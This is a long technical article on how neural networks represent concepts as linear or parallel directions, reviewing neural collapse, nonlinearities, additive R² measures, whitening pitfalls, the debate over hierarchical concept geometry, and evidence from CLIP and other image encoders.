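When the means of four classes (red circles, red squares, blue circles and blue squares) form a regular tetrahedron, the edge from red circle to red square is perpendicular to the edge from blue circle to blue square. A probe that uses the difference of means between red circles and red squares therefore classifies the shape of blue figures at chance, even though a flat boundary can separate the four classes into any two groups.

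The tetrahedron is the four-class case of a pattern that Papyan, Han and Donoho described in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020). They kept training classifiers that had stopped making errors on the training data, while the loss continued to fall. In the last layer, each class's activations drew together around their mean. The class means, measured from their overall average, approached equal lengths and equal angles. The classifier's weight vectors became proportional to these means, and it came to pick the class with the nearest mean.

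For K classes, the centred class means end up forming a regular simplex. The cosine between any two of them is −1/(K − 1), the lowest possible for K vectors separated by equal angles. For four classes, the angle is about 109.5°.

The linear model also reproduces the collapse within each class. If all members of a class have the same target, variation among them is unrelated to the targets, so k = 0 and this variation doesn't grow. The distances between class means grow without limit, so the clouds shrink to points relative to those distances. In *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (2020), collapse also emerges in a model that optimises the activations directly, without a network to produce them. Uselis and colleagues also optimised activations directly, but with a separate label for each concept, and the resulting activations were largely additive.

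With less idealised inputs, some parallelism remains after training. With v_x = 0.5 and one label per combination, a network with one hidden layer ends at a score of 0.17, about half that of its inputs. With six hidden layers, the score falls to 0.05. Depth therefore reduces parallelism when there is one label per combination, but increases it with the other kind of label.

### Where full collapse does not occur

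Collapse to a regular simplex depends on several conditions. *Understanding Representation of Deep Equilibrium Models from Neural Collapse Perspective* (2024) states the result for balanced datasets, in which all classes are equally common. According to *Linguistic Collapse* (2024), the labels must also be free of noise, so that identical or very similar activations belong to the same class, and training must continue past zero error towards zero loss. Next-token prediction violates these conditions because some words are far more common than others, and because the same text can have many correct continuations, so a language model can't reach zero error.

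The layer also needs enough dimensions. A regular simplex with K corners spans K − 1 dimensions, so the 32,000 tokens of LLaMA-2 cannot form one in 4,096 dimensions. *A Study of Neural Collapse Phenomenon* (2023) describes a generalised hypothesis that drops the requirement of equal angles and instead predicts that the classes spread uniformly over a sphere, as far apart as possible.

*Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) points out that collapse is defined by class means averaged only over training examples. New examples of the same classes may scatter more widely or have different means, so collapse during training does not guarantee a simplex on new data.

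Proofs of perfect parallelism also depend on conditions. Wang, Johnston and Fusi, cited by Yang and colleagues, proved that the last layer of a network has perfectly parallel concept shifts at the global optimum of the loss, for any number of concepts. The final formula agrees with this result when the labels describe each concept separately, because v_y is then zero. It also agrees with the limit that Jiang and colleagues derived for gradient descent. But targets derived from natural text can have a sizeable interaction part, and then the formula predicts a score of 1 only if the inputs have no interaction part.

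### What nonlinear functions change

Most networks apply a nonlinear function to each unit of a layer after the matrix multiplication. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and leaky ReLU multiplies them by a number ω between 0 and 1. The error function, erf, is an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. Yang and colleagues prove that, in very wide networks with one hidden layer and data of the kind described above, neither leaky ReLU nor erf can raise a positive parallelism score, and in general they lower it.

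A single unit shows how ReLU does this. Suppose its value is 2 for red squares, 0 for red circles and blue squares, and −2 for blue circles. Going from circle to square then adds 2 in both colours. ReLU changes the −2 to 0, so the shift is still 2 for red but now 0 for blue. The unit now responds only to red squares, so its output depends partly on an interaction between shape and colour. For a very wide layer in which the shape and colour parts are equally strong and do not interact, the published formulas show that ReLU lowers the score from 1 to 0.47. Leaky ReLU with ω = 0.5 lowers it only to 0.92.

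Erf is symmetric about zero, so it leaves the score at 1 in that case, but it lowers the score if the layer already contains some interaction. For example, if shape, colour and interaction account for 50%, 30% and 20% of the squared length, the score is 0.43 before erf and 0.32 after it when the curve is very steep.

The reason becomes visible when the score is written in terms of dot products. For tight clouds with dot products scaled so that each class mean has a product of 1 with itself,

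α = (p − r) / (1 − q),

where p is the dot product of two class means that share only their shape, q that of two that share only their colour, and r that of two that share neither. In a wide layer, the nonlinearity replaces each dot product by a value on a rising curve. For ReLU this curve is steepest near 1, so the function preserves more of the gap 1 − q than of p − r. For erf the curve is equally steep near −1, and the two effects cancel if the four means form a parallelogram centred on zero.

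Nonlinearity also changes what the network learns. For erf, the final score before the nonlinearity stays close to the linear formula if the curve is shallow and the readout penalty is weak enough. ReLU networks deviate from the formula much more. Targets without an interaction part always lead to a score of 1 in a linear network, but in a ReLU network with equally strong shape and colour signals, they do so only if v_x is at most 1. At v_x = 3, the final score before the nonlinearity is 0.12, and it falls towards −1 as v_x increases. For leaky ReLU with ω = 0.5, the threshold for v_x is 9.

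This dependence on the inputs arises because a ReLU unit learns only from inputs that activate it. Suppose the four class means before the nonlinearity form a square centred on zero. Red squares and blue circles have opposite values on every unit, so no unit is active for both, and the same holds for red circles and blue squares. Classes that share one property have perpendicular targets, so they don't affect each other either. Each class therefore trains its units independently, which strengthens the interaction as much as the shape part, even though the targets contain no interaction. The inputs alone then determine which of the two grows faster, and the square is stable only if the shape part of the inputs is stronger than the interaction part.

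The result doesn't contradict the proof by Wang and co-workers, which concerns the global optimum and doesn't show that training reaches it. It also offers an explanation for earlier experiments by Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi, in which tanh, another S-shaped function, often produced more parallel representations than ReLU. Yang and colleagues conjecture that sensitivity to the inputs may help ReLU-like functions in next-token prediction, where nobody can design clean targets but the text itself may have a clear structure.

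### Tests in trained networks

Yang and colleagues tested the predictions about initial weights and depth in small residual networks (ResNets), image networks in which each block adds an update to its input. They trained these networks, which used ReLU, on computer-generated pictures of red and blue cubes and spheres. The object's size and orientation and the colours of the floor and wall varied at random. Each result is an average over 20 random starts.

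The highest score reached during training fell as the initial weights grew. The final score rose as the number of blocks increased from two to eight, and it also rose from block to block within the eight-block networks. The labels in the depth experiment included an interaction part, with v_y = 0.25, so the targets had a score of only 0.6. These trends match the linear theory but do not test its exact values, because the networks were nonlinear, used a different optimiser and trained for a fixed 50 passes through the data.

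Recordings from macaques offer a looser comparison. Boats, tables, fruits and animals differ in whether they are natural and whether they have limbs (or legs). In equally large samples of recording sites, the parallelism scores for both properties were about 0.68 higher in the inferior temporal cortex than in V4, an earlier visual area. For limbs, a classifier trained on half of the categories and tested on the other half scored 0.60 in the inferior temporal cortex and 0.37 in V4, where chance is 0.5. This rise along the visual pathway fits the depth prediction, but many other theories of vision could predict it too.

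Yang and colleagues tested the effect of nonlinearity in large models by changing only the layer just before the measured activations, for a single pass through the network. They replaced GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU that transformers often use in each layer, with a function that returns its input unchanged. In gated layers, which multiply two signals, they removed only the nonlinear part of the gate.

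In DINOv3, an image model with 24 layers, this change raised or preserved the parallelism score for shape at every layer. Scores without the change also tended to rise from layer to layer. In Gemma 4 E2B, a language model, the test covered 18 bilingual concepts, such as English to Spanish, with 80 word pairs each. The score for a concept was the average cosine between the difference vectors of all its pairs. Removing the final layer's nonlinearity raised this score for all 18 concepts and raised the mean from 0.207 to 0.242.

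Probes trained on 40 word pairs of each concept and tested on the other 40 improved only slightly, from an average accuracy of 94.4% to 95.3%. Accuracy rose or stayed the same for 17 concepts and fell for French to Spanish, from 85.0% to 83.8%. The probes already worked well at a score of 0.207, which corresponds to an angle of about 78° between typical difference vectors. Part of that angle comes from quirks of individual words, because each difference vector is computed from a single pair.

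The consistent direction of these changes supports the claim that nonlinearity weakens parallelism, but the experiment differs from the theorem's setting. The proof covers erf and leaky ReLU in a wide network with one hidden layer and compares activations immediately before and after the nonlinearity. The transformer test uses GELU and measures the residual stream, which also carries the output of all earlier layers. Replacing GELU also changes the size of the layer's update, so showing that removing the nonlinearity caused the improvement would require comparing it with other changes of similar size.

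## How linear structure is measured, and what can mislead

Probes on Gemma 4 E2B could work well despite a low parallelism score because accuracy and cosine measure different things. Most studies of linear structure rely on one or more of four measures:

| Measure | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | A flat boundary separates the values of a concept | Whether the shifts agree across contexts, and whether the network uses the information |
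| Cosine between difference vectors | The shifts point in similar directions in the contexts compared | Whether they have equal lengths, as a parallelogram requires |
| Variance explained by an additive fit | Sums of per-concept vectors reproduce most of the variation | Whether the remaining error falls on the concept of interest |
| Intervention | Changing the activations in a certain way changes the output | Whether unaltered activations carry the concept in the same way |

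### The additive fit

To measure how nearly additive a set of activations is, Uselis and colleagues fit one vector to each concept value:

1. Subtract the overall mean from every activation.
2. For each concept value, average the centred activations of all inputs that share it.
3. Predict each centred activation as the sum of the averages for its concept values.
4. Compute R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the overall mean).

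An R² of 1 means exact additivity. The simple averages in step 2 give the best additive fit when all combinations are equally common. When they are not, the average for red also includes part of the shape shift, as in the earlier example where most red figures were circles, so the best fit requires a regression on all concepts at once.

The parallelogram with the displaced corner shows the calculation. Its means are (1, 1) for red circles, (4, 2) for red squares, (2, 5) for blue circles and (9, 4) for blue squares, and the overall mean is (4, 3). After subtracting the overall mean, the average is (1.5, 1.5) for blue and (2.5, 0) for squares. The prediction for blue squares is (4, 3) + (1.5, 1.5) + (2.5, 0) = (8, 4.5), which misses the actual mean by (1, −0.5). The other three errors have the same length. The squared errors total 5 and the squared distances from the overall mean total 48,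 so R² is 1 − 5/48 ≈ 0.90.

R² can be high even when shifts are badly misaligned. In the four-point example, the two shape shifts have a cosine of −0.6, yet R² is 0.71. Adding a third coordinate to the layer, equal to 20 for red figures and −20 for blue ones, raises R² to 0.99 but leaves the cosine at −0.6. R² rises because colour now accounts for almost all the variation and is almost perfectly additive.

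Uselis and colleagues guard against this by whitening the activations before they compute R². Whitening rescales the space so that the data have variance 1 in every direction. Without it, R² is an average over the principal axes of the data, weighted by the variance along each axis. Whitening makes the weights equal. In the two-dimensional four-point example, the additive fit explains all the variation in the first coordinate and 69% in the second, which has 13 times the variance, so whitening raises R² from 0.71 to 0.85. For the displaced corner, whitening lowers R² from 0.90 to 0.84.

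Whitening can also make the score meaningless. If four class means do not lie in a plane, whitening moves them to the corners of a regular tetrahedron, so R² is 0.67 however they were originally arranged. With ten colours and ten shapes, whitening a hundred affinely independent means always gives an R² of 18/99, or 0.18. Random means also give 0.18 on average without whitening, so an R² of 0.18 on such a grid is not evidence of additivity.

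Before whitening, Uselis and colleagues project the activations onto the span of the probe weights, which discards information unrelated to the concepts in the dataset. The projection also removes dimensions, so the whitened score can again depend on the geometry. But interactions outside that span no longer count against additivity.

### What a change of coordinates preserves

Yao and colleagues ask which of these quantities would survive a change of coordinates. Suppose an invertible matrix A and a vector t change every activation z to Az + t. As in the earlier stretching example, differences of means and probe weights change in opposite ways: v becomes Av, and w becomes (Aᵀ)⁻¹w. An affine relation with coefficients c_i survives because

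Σ c_i (A m_i + t) = A Σ c_i m_i + t Σ c_i = 0.

Cosines and lengths have no such protection. Take means at (0, 0) for red circles, (2, 2) for red squares, (2, −2) for blue circles and (4, 0) for blue squares, and multiply the first coordinate by 3:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Shape shift | (2, 2) | (6, 2) |
| Colour shift | (2, −2) | (6, −2) |
| Cosine between the two shifts | 0 | 0.8 |
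| Red circle − red square − blue circle + blue square | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Weights of the shape probe | (1, 1) | (1/3, 1) |
| Change in the probe's reading from circle to square | 4 | 4 |
| Cosine between shape shift and probe weights | 1 | 0.6 |

The parallelogram remains a parallelogram and the probe works as before, but the two concepts are no longer orthogonal and the probe's weights no longer point along the shape shift.

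The invariance holds only for exact relations. When a relation is approximate, the size of the error depends on the coordinates. With the displaced corner, multiplying the second coordinate by 10 changes the parallelism score from 0.89 to −0.62. Real activations satisfy affine relations only approximately, so any statement about how closely they do so needs a chosen scale. Whitened R² stays the same under any invertible linear change of coordinates, because whitening undoes the change, but it gives directions with hardly any variance as much weight as those with the most.

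Yao and colleagues classify common measures by which transformations of the activations leave them unchanged. Rotation and uniform scaling preserve cosines and the order of distances between activations, but scaling changes lengths. This matters for interventions because a steering vector's strength depends on its length. One widely used steering method gives the vectors for different behaviours the same length within a layer but does not adjust for the growth of activations from layer to layer. Another does not rescale the vectors. The same coefficient therefore produces different displacements in the two methods.

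Attention, the step in which a transformer combines information from different tokens, takes dot products between vectors called queries and keys. Multiplying all keys by an invertible matrix and all queries by its inverse transpose leaves every dot product unchanged, but can change the cosine between two keys. Yao and colleagues discuss KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding keys according to their cosines. KeyDiff could therefore discard different tokens in two networks that compute exactly the same function. Yao and colleagues propose instead measuring how much the attention scores change on average when one key replaces another, which is the same in both networks. This particular change of coordinates does not affect the residual stream, so the objection does not apply to cosines measured there.

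Yao and colleagues accept that the angles in a trained network are facts about that network, since it has definite coordinates. They argue that researchers who want to attribute the angles to anything beyond that one network must show that they recur across random initializations and training runs.

### Orthogonality by chance

Even in fixed coordinates, a cosine near zero may mean very little, because random directions in high dimensions are usually almost orthogonal. If we choose the first axis along one random unit vector, its cosine with a second is the second vector's first coordinate. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d, and the standard deviation of the cosine is 1/√d. In 4,096 dimensions this is 1/64, or about 0.016, and 95% of random pairs have a cosine between −0.031 and 0.031.

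A cosine of 0.01 between the directions for gender and language is therefore weak evidence of structure, because two unrelated random vectors in such a high-dimensional space would give a similar value. A cosine of 0.2 between the gender shifts in English and French would be strong evidence, since it would lie almost 13 standard deviations from zero.

This calculation assumes that all directions are equally likely. If the variances along the principal axes are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the standard deviation is approximately √(Σλ²) / Σλ. For a layer of 4,096 dimensions with all its variance spread evenly over 100 of them, this gives 0.1. Whitening equalises the variances and lowers the standard deviation to 1/√d, so it tends to make unrelated vectors closer to orthogonal even if the network has learnt nothing about them.

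Nearly orthogonal representations do not show that the concepts they represent are independent. Jiang and colleagues found in simulations that, given enough dimensions, their simplified language model tended to learn nearly orthogonal representations regardless of how the concepts depended on each other.

### The dispute over hierarchical concepts

These problems were especially serious for a claim about categories and their members. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) extended the earlier theory of concept directions to properties such as "is an animal". Under this theory, adding the vector for "animal" to a context vector should make animal words more likely without changing the odds of mammals against birds. The "animal" vector should therefore be orthogonal to the difference between the "mammal" and "bird"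 vectors. By a similar argument, it should also be orthogonal to the difference between the "mammal" and "animal" vectors.

They tested this on the token vectors of Gemma-2B, whitened as the causal inner product requires. They took 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by the relation "is a kind of". Each category had at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary. For each one, they estimated a vector on which its words have large and similar projections, and they found the predicted right angles.

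Golechha and Nandi (2024), in *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense*, ran the same code on two sets of categories that should not have this geometry. One set contained emotions, where they expected joy and sadness to point in opposite directions. The other contained five lists of unrelated words, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". Both sets produced plots that looked much like those for animals. They argued that a transformation that makes opposites appear orthogonal is a poor tool for studying concepts, because moving away from sadness would not lead towards joy.

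A longer version, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025), adds a mathematical argument. If a layer has at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens, whitening can make all token vectors exactly orthogonal. Any invented hierarchy then satisfies the theorem. Their example uses the letters a to f as tokens, where a, b and c are "bleggs" and only a is a "lant". With whitened token vectors e_a to e_f of length 1, the vector for "blegg" is (e_a + e_b + e_c)/3 and the vector for "lant" is e_a. Their difference is (2e_a − e_b − e_c)/3, and its dot product with the "blegg" vector is (2 − 1 − 1)/9 = 0.

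Gemma-2B has about 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, so the exact result does not apply. Golechha and colleagues expect deviations of order 1/√2048, or about 0.02, and consider most of the published results consistent with that. They also obtained similar plots from random, untrained token vectors.

In the comments on Golechha and Nandi's post, a co-author of the original paper replied that the post's plot of joy and sadness did not use an estimated vector for joy. With an estimated vector, the cosine between joy and sadness was 0.22, about ten standard deviations above chance. A positive cosine makes sense if both vectors share a component for emotion. In the theory, moving from sadness to joy means adding the difference between their vectors, not subtracting the sadness vector.

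The author accepted that the first version of the paper lacked sufficient baselines and described three new ones. One replaced each parent category with a random one. The cosine between child minus parent and parent was then no longer near zero, which the author took as evidence against an effect of high dimension alone. Lee and colleagues point out that this result is nearly automatic. For a child vector v and an unrelated parent vector r,

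(v − r)·r = v·r − ‖r‖² ≈ −‖r‖²,

which cannot be zero. If the vectors have equal lengths, the cosine is about −0.71.

The criticism goes too far in one respect. By the same formula, a cosine near zero for a real parent requires v·r ≈ ‖r‖², so the child vector's projection onto the parent vector must nearly equal the parent vector. Two unrelated high-dimensional vectors would not meet this condition. Another possible explanation, also trivial, is that the words for mammals are also among the words for animals.

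The second baseline showed this effect by shuffling the token vectors among the words. This made the categories meaningless but kept them nested, and the right angles remained. To see why, suppose each category is represented by the simple average of its words' vectors, and a parent category has N words with independent random vectors, each of squared length d. A child category's average, taken over a subset of these words, has an expected dot product of d/N with the parent's average. The expected squared length of the parent's average is also d/N, so the difference between child and parent is orthogonal to the parent on average.

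For the third baseline, Park and colleagues split the training words so that the parent and child averages shared none, and inclusion could no longer produce the result. The orthogonality disappeared in the shuffled vocabulary, as expected. There, if the child average uses n words and the parent average uses N different ones, the expected cosine is about −1/√(1 + N/n), or −0.45 when the parent has four times as many words. With the original token vectors, the orthogonality persisted. This is the strongest evidence in the exchange, because neither high dimension nor shared words explains it. It supports the relation between parents and children, but it does not make near-zero cosines between unrelated concepts meaningful, because chance also predicts those.

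A real effect can still have a simpler cause than the one in the theory. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, start from the observation that words closer together in WordNet tend to occur near each other more often. Suppose the dot product of two word vectors is a function f of their distance in the hierarchy. "Bird" and "fish" are both one step from "animal", so

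animal · (bird − fish) = f(1) − f(1) = 0.

This right angle follows from symmetry, without any requirement about how the model should respond to interventions. Nava and Wyart also predict that, after a general first direction, the direction with the next most variance should separate the largest branches, such as plants and animals, and directions with less variance should separate smaller branches. They found this pattern in simple word vectors and in the token vectors of Gemma-2B.

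### Choosing a control

As the shuffled vocabulary shows, a control is informative only if it removes the suspected cause and keeps everything else the same. When a probe is accurate, the suspected cause is usually its number of adjustable weights. Refitting the probe to random labels shows how much it can memorise. If the same words occur in the training and test data, each word should keep one random label throughout, because assigning a new label at each occurrence would hide memorisation of words. Park and colleagues ran a related test by estimating category vectors from some of the words and projecting the others onto them. Members of a category should score 1 and other words 0. Held-out members averaged near 1 and random words near 0, but this pattern disappeared when they shuffled the vocabulary.

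An untrained network controls for structure that comes from the inputs and the architecture. Random weights do not erase the similarities between images, so an additive fit can score above chance before training. Uselis and colleagues found that directions were more similar within a concept than across concepts even in a randomly initialised image encoder. Only the improvement over such a network can be attributed to training. Random token vectors are a different control because they contain no information about the words.

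Shuffling the attribute labels across examples keeps the activations and the number of examples with each label, but breaks the link between them. Lee and colleagues report that a 2025 study by Guo and co-workers found that embeddings aligned with attributes such as gender, age and occupation more closely than under random pairings. A significant result is evidence of some link, but it does not show that the attributes combine additively. The test is also limited when there are few attribute combinations. The four means with the displaced corner can be assigned to the four combinations in 24 ways, but these give only three values of R² (0.90, 0.63 and 0.48). Eight of the assignments, including the correct one, share the highest value, so the test cannot give a p-value below 0.33.

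Testing a shift or a probe on held-out contexts, such as whole combinations of concepts, languages or types of text, shows whether it carries over, as in cross-condition generalisation. For an intervention, adding a random vector of the same length shows how much of the effect comes from disturbing the activations at all, and measuring unrelated concepts shows whether the change is specific to the target concept.

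### A claim that evidence can refute

Lee and colleagues define a linear representation for one model, layer, feature and input distribution, so that evidence can refute a claim that one exists. To specify the feature, researchers must state how to label inputs, how to score errors and how much error to tolerate. If the score is the share of inputs misclassified and the tolerance is 0.05, "the model represents sentiment linearly" becomes, for example, "at layer 15 of this model, some linear probe distinguishes positive from negative film reviews in this collection with at least 95% accuracy". The claim is false if no linear probe at that layer reaches this accuracy.

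Researchers must also specify whether the claim concerns formation or use. Formation means that the activations satisfy the probe condition. For use, Lee and colleagues also require that a specified intervention on the activation produce the corresponding change in the output. The intervention can add a vector to the activation, or it can rotate the activation, replace some of its coordinates with those from a different input, and rotate it back. If those coordinates carry sentiment, replacing a positive review's coordinates with a negative review's should produce the output appropriate for a negative review.

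Lee and colleagues find that many studies cite the linear representation hypothesis to justify linear tools, even when the supporting evidence comes from a different layer or feature from the one being studied. Their findings can still be valid observations, but without a comparison with nonlinear methods, these studies do not show that a linear tool was the right choice.

The proposed definition covers separability better than it covers relations among averages, and the four-point example meets the definition's formation condition for both concepts. A claim about additive structure therefore also has to specify the contexts, the measure and the chance level. If the measure involves angles or lengths, the claim also has to specify the coordinates, for the reason Yao and colleagues give.

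## Evidence from vision models

Researchers can use a graphics program to draw every combination of a few concepts. They then know the value of each concept in every picture and can test for additive structure across all the combinations. Ordinary photographs don't provide such a complete set, so evidence from them mostly concerns whether linear probes can decode a property at all.

### Reading attributes from image classifiers

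Reizinger and colleagues tested their theory on photographs from ImageNet-X, which people have labeled with attributes such as unusual brightness, shape or texture. They used two networks, ResNet50 and ViT-B/16, both trained to name the object in a photograph. They gave each linear probe equal numbers of pictures with and without the attribute, so guessing would score 50%. The probes scored significantly above that for most attributes after a correction for 85 comparisons. Probes could also detect a few attributes, such as "darker" and "brighter", from the raw pixels or from untrained networks, so training does not explain those results.

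The effect of training is clearer in rendered pictures with known properties. Reizinger and colleagues trained a small ResNet only to recognise an object's category, then used a linear map to predict other properties from its activations. For object size in a set of three-dimensional scenes, the correlation between predicted and true values was 0.21 when predicting from pixels and 0.99 when predicting from activations. For horizontal position in dSprites, a set of simple flat shapes, pixels alone gave 0.92. The study left out periodic properties such as orientation because a network may place them on a curve.

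These experiments support the measurement version of the linear representation hypothesis. They do not test whether a change in size shifts the activation by the same vector for every kind of object.

### Additive text vectors in CLIP

Evidence for shared shifts came from CLIP, a pair of networks that encode images and texts as vectors in one space. Training gives an image and its caption a large dot product and mismatched pairs a small one. In *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023) studied the text vectors of phrases that combine concepts, such as "a photo of a red car". They approximated these vectors with the additive fit described earlier, which here gives one vector per colour and one per object. They call the per-concept vectors "ideal words" because each is an average over many phrases and differs from CLIP's vector for the word alone.

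In three-dimensional projections, phrases with two or three varying parts formed roughly parallel edges and faces. Repeated words could produce some of this regularity, but a similar pattern appeared for "king", "queen", "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl", which have no words in common.

The log-odds argument for language models also applies to CLIP, with images in place of contexts. If the image vectors span the space, the text vectors are exactly additive if and only if colour and object are independent under the model's probabilities, given any image. The phrase "green house" shows how independence can fail. Given a picture of a glasshouse, changing "red" to "green" should raise the phrase's probability by a larger factor when the noun is "house" than when it is "car". Trager and colleagues replaced the vector for "green house" with its additive approximation and passed it to Stable Diffusion,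 an image generator. In the resulting images, "green" meant the colour, as it does with most other objects, so the approximation had removed a real interaction between the words.

They also prove that a weaker condition would be enough if it held for image vectors in every direction. The ranking of colours must be the same whichever object the text names, and the ranking of objects must be the same whichever colour it names. An image vector then has a positive dot product with the difference between two colours for one object exactly when it has a positive dot product with that difference for any other object, so these differences must be parallel. The same holds for differences between objects, so the four points form a parallelogram unless they lie on one line. Real images do not cover every direction, so the points may not form an exact parallelogram in practice.

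Trager and colleagues then used the approximation for practical tasks. On MIT-States, where each image is labeled with an attribute and an object, they replaced 28,175 caption vectors with 360 ideal words. The share of images with both attribute and object correct rose from 7.7% to 11.5%. On UT Zappos, a collection of shoe pictures, that share fell from 12.4% to 10.8%.

However, classification accuracy is weak evidence for additivity. Trager and colleagues show that the additive vectors produce the same classifications as the originals whenever the most likely value of each concept does not depend on the others. This condition can hold even if the interaction term is large.

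Averaging can also remove an unwanted association. In the Waterbirds dataset, the background is a misleading clue to whether a bird is a waterbird or a landbird. When Trager and colleagues averaged each bird's text vector over descriptions of both backgrounds, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 45.3% to 64.6%, and average accuracy rose from 84.4% to 88.0%. In classifying hair colour in celebrity photographs, where gender is the misleading clue, accuracy on the worst group rose from 72.8% to 83.9%, but average accuracy fell from 87.6% to 85.5%.

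Their retrieval experiment comes closer to testing a parallelogram. The task was to find a picture of a particular garment in a described setting, given five example pictures of the garment. To represent "a person wearing this shirt on a couch", they took the text vector for a person wearing any shirt on a couch, subtracted the mean image vector of shirts and added the mean image vector of the particular shirt. The mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the position of the correct picture in the results, was 37.0%, but it fell to 22.1% when they skipped the subtraction. A method that trained a new word for each garment scored 28.4%. A shift measured between image vectors was therefore still useful when added to a text vector. As in word analogies, though, the nearest vector can be the right one even if the shift is only approximately correct.

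### Additive fits in image encoders

Uselis and colleagues measured the geometry of image vectors in a much wider range of models. Several were versions of CLIP. SigLIP is also trained on images with captions, but its loss treats every possible match as a separate yes-or-no question. The DINO models learn from images without captions or labels. The main experiments used three datasets with one picture for each combination of concept values:

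| Dataset | Concepts and number of values | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| PUG-Animal: rendered animals in realistic scenes | background (64), animal (68), size (3), texture (3) | 39,168 |
| dSprites: flat shapes | colour (10), shape (3), size (6), orientation (10), horizontal position (10), vertical position (10) | 180,000 |
| MPI3D: real objects | object colour (6), shape (6), size (2), camera height (3), background colour (3), horizontal axis (10), vertical axis (10) | 64,800 |

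Uselis and colleagues kept the encoders fixed. For each concept, they trained a linear probe on 10% of the combinations and tested it on another 10%. They then projected the image vectors onto the span of the probe weights, whitened the projected vectors and calculated the R² of the additive fit.

The scores were about 0.4 to 0.6 for trained encoders and 0.12 to 0.42 for a randomly initialised CLIP-type encoder. Within each dataset, every trained model scored above the random one; the ranges overlap only because they pool the datasets. The random baseline is high because an untrained network preserves similarities between pictures, and the projection selects directions that help to predict the concepts. The flexibility of the fit does not explain the high baseline. On PUG-Animal, the fit has 134 free vectors besides the mean for 39,168 pictures, so it would explain only about 0.3% of the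 variation in unrelated data.

An R² of about 0.5 is hard to interpret without knowing which concepts the fit explains. Uselis and colleagues give a two-dimensional example in which the vectors contain no information about the second concept, yet the whitened score is 0.564. A score averaged over all directions can therefore combine a nearly additive concept with one that is absent or depends strongly on context.

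With one picture per combination, all of the remaining error counts as interaction, not as noise between different pictures of the same combination. Uselis and colleagues found that this error was spread over many directions in the two models they examined, and concluded that it had no structure. The spread alone does not establish this, because interactions between 64 backgrounds and 68 animals have 63 × 67 = 4,221 degrees of freedom, enough for a systematic pattern to occupy many directions too.

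To test less regular data, they used ImageNet-AO, whose images are each labeled with an adjective and a noun, including many unusual pairs. They kept the 80 most common adjectives and nouns, which left 3,243 images and many combinations with no images. Because of these gaps, they fitted the adjective and noun vectors by regression. They also used CLIP's text vectors in place of trained probes. Models with higher R² again had higher accuracy, this time on the whole dataset. The random encoder's R² stayed below 0.1.

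### Angles within and across concepts

The theorem about transfer to unseen combinations also predicts right angles between the shifts for different concepts. Uselis and colleagues tested this by subtracting each concept's mean from the vectors for its values, then calculating absolute cosines between vectors for different concepts in the original coordinates. These averaged about 0.09 to 0.12 in the trained models, corresponding to angles of 83° to 85°, compared with 0.32 in the untrained encoder. Uniformly random directions in 768 dimensions would average 0.03, so some overlap between concepts remains.

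Vectors for different values of the same concept had average cosines of about 0.53 to 0.55. This "within-concept similarity" compares the vectors for two values, such as red and blue, whereas a parallelism score compares the shift from red to blue for two different objects. The similarity also depends on how many values the concept has. Two values always give 1, because their centred vectors are opposites. Three equidistant values give 0.5, and many values along a straight line give 1.

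The gap between within-concept and across-concept cosines was smaller on ImageNet-AO, where each concept had 80 values. In one CLIP model, the average cosine was 0.10 between nouns, 0.14 between adjectives and 0.07 between a noun and an adjective. In the untrained encoder, the average was 0.49 both within and across concepts. Training therefore seems to separate the directions, but the gap is not by itself evidence that a concept produces the same shift in every context.

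### The link with accuracy on unseen combinations

On all three complete grids, models with a higher R² were more accurate on combinations absent from the probes' training data. The correlation persisted when Uselis and colleagues trained the probes on anywhere from 0.1% to 99.9% of the combinations, although it flattened where most models were already near perfect accuracy. The accuracy is an average over separate concepts. If six probes are each 90% accurate, all six can be right on anywhere from 40% to 90% of pictures.

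The theorem predicts this pattern, but additive structure may not be its cause. For example, an encoder that captures little information about texture would have both low accuracy for texture and little additive variation associated with it. Image quality could have a similar effect. In a PUG-Animal test that used text vectors as probes, the images that best fit the additive model generally showed clean scenes in which the animal, its size and its texture were easy to see.

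Accuracy and R² also depend on the same probes, because the probes that determine accuracy also determine the directions in which R² is calculated. When Uselis and colleagues trained the probes on more combinations, R² rose, even though the encoder and its activations had not changed. Better probes can therefore raise both accuracy and R², which makes the correlation between them weaker evidence than it would be if the two measurements were independent, although this does not explain all differences between models.

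A causal test would change the interaction term while keeping the training data and the information about each concept the same. One way is to compare training runs that differ only in a penalty on interactions. It would also help to compare how much accuracy drops from seen to unseen combinations, since a generally better encoder can do well on both.

The partial fit supports the claim that sums of per-concept vectors capture a substantial part of the information that linear probes use, but it rules out exact additive structure for these models and grids. It does not show that the part these sums miss harms transfer, because probes with wide margins can tolerate moderate departures from a parallelogram.

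### Curves and surfaces

Additive structure does not determine how the values of a single concept are arranged. In the CLIP-type model that Uselis and colleagues examined most closely, one dimension was enough to capture 95% of the variation among six sizes in dSprites, but four dimensions were needed for ten positions on the vertical axis in MPI3D. Orientation in dSprites formed a smooth, slightly curved path in a plane. Such a curve contradicts the idea that every concept has one direction, but an additive fit can reproduce it exactly if the same curve appears in every context.

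Curvature does affect what happens between two measured values. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks*, a research post from a company that studies the internals of AI models, describes a small network trained to predict the next picture of a car in a valley. The network's image encoder places the car's positions along a curve. When the researchers moved an activation along a smooth curve fitted to these positions, the car in the predicted picture moved smoothly over the hills. When they moved it in a straight line between two positions, it passed through activations that produced garbled pictures or made the car jump elsewhere. Adding the full difference between two points on the curve still leads from one to the other, but adding half of it may not lead to the position halfway between. This is evidence against a single direction for position, but because the example involves only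 position, it does not test additivity across concepts.

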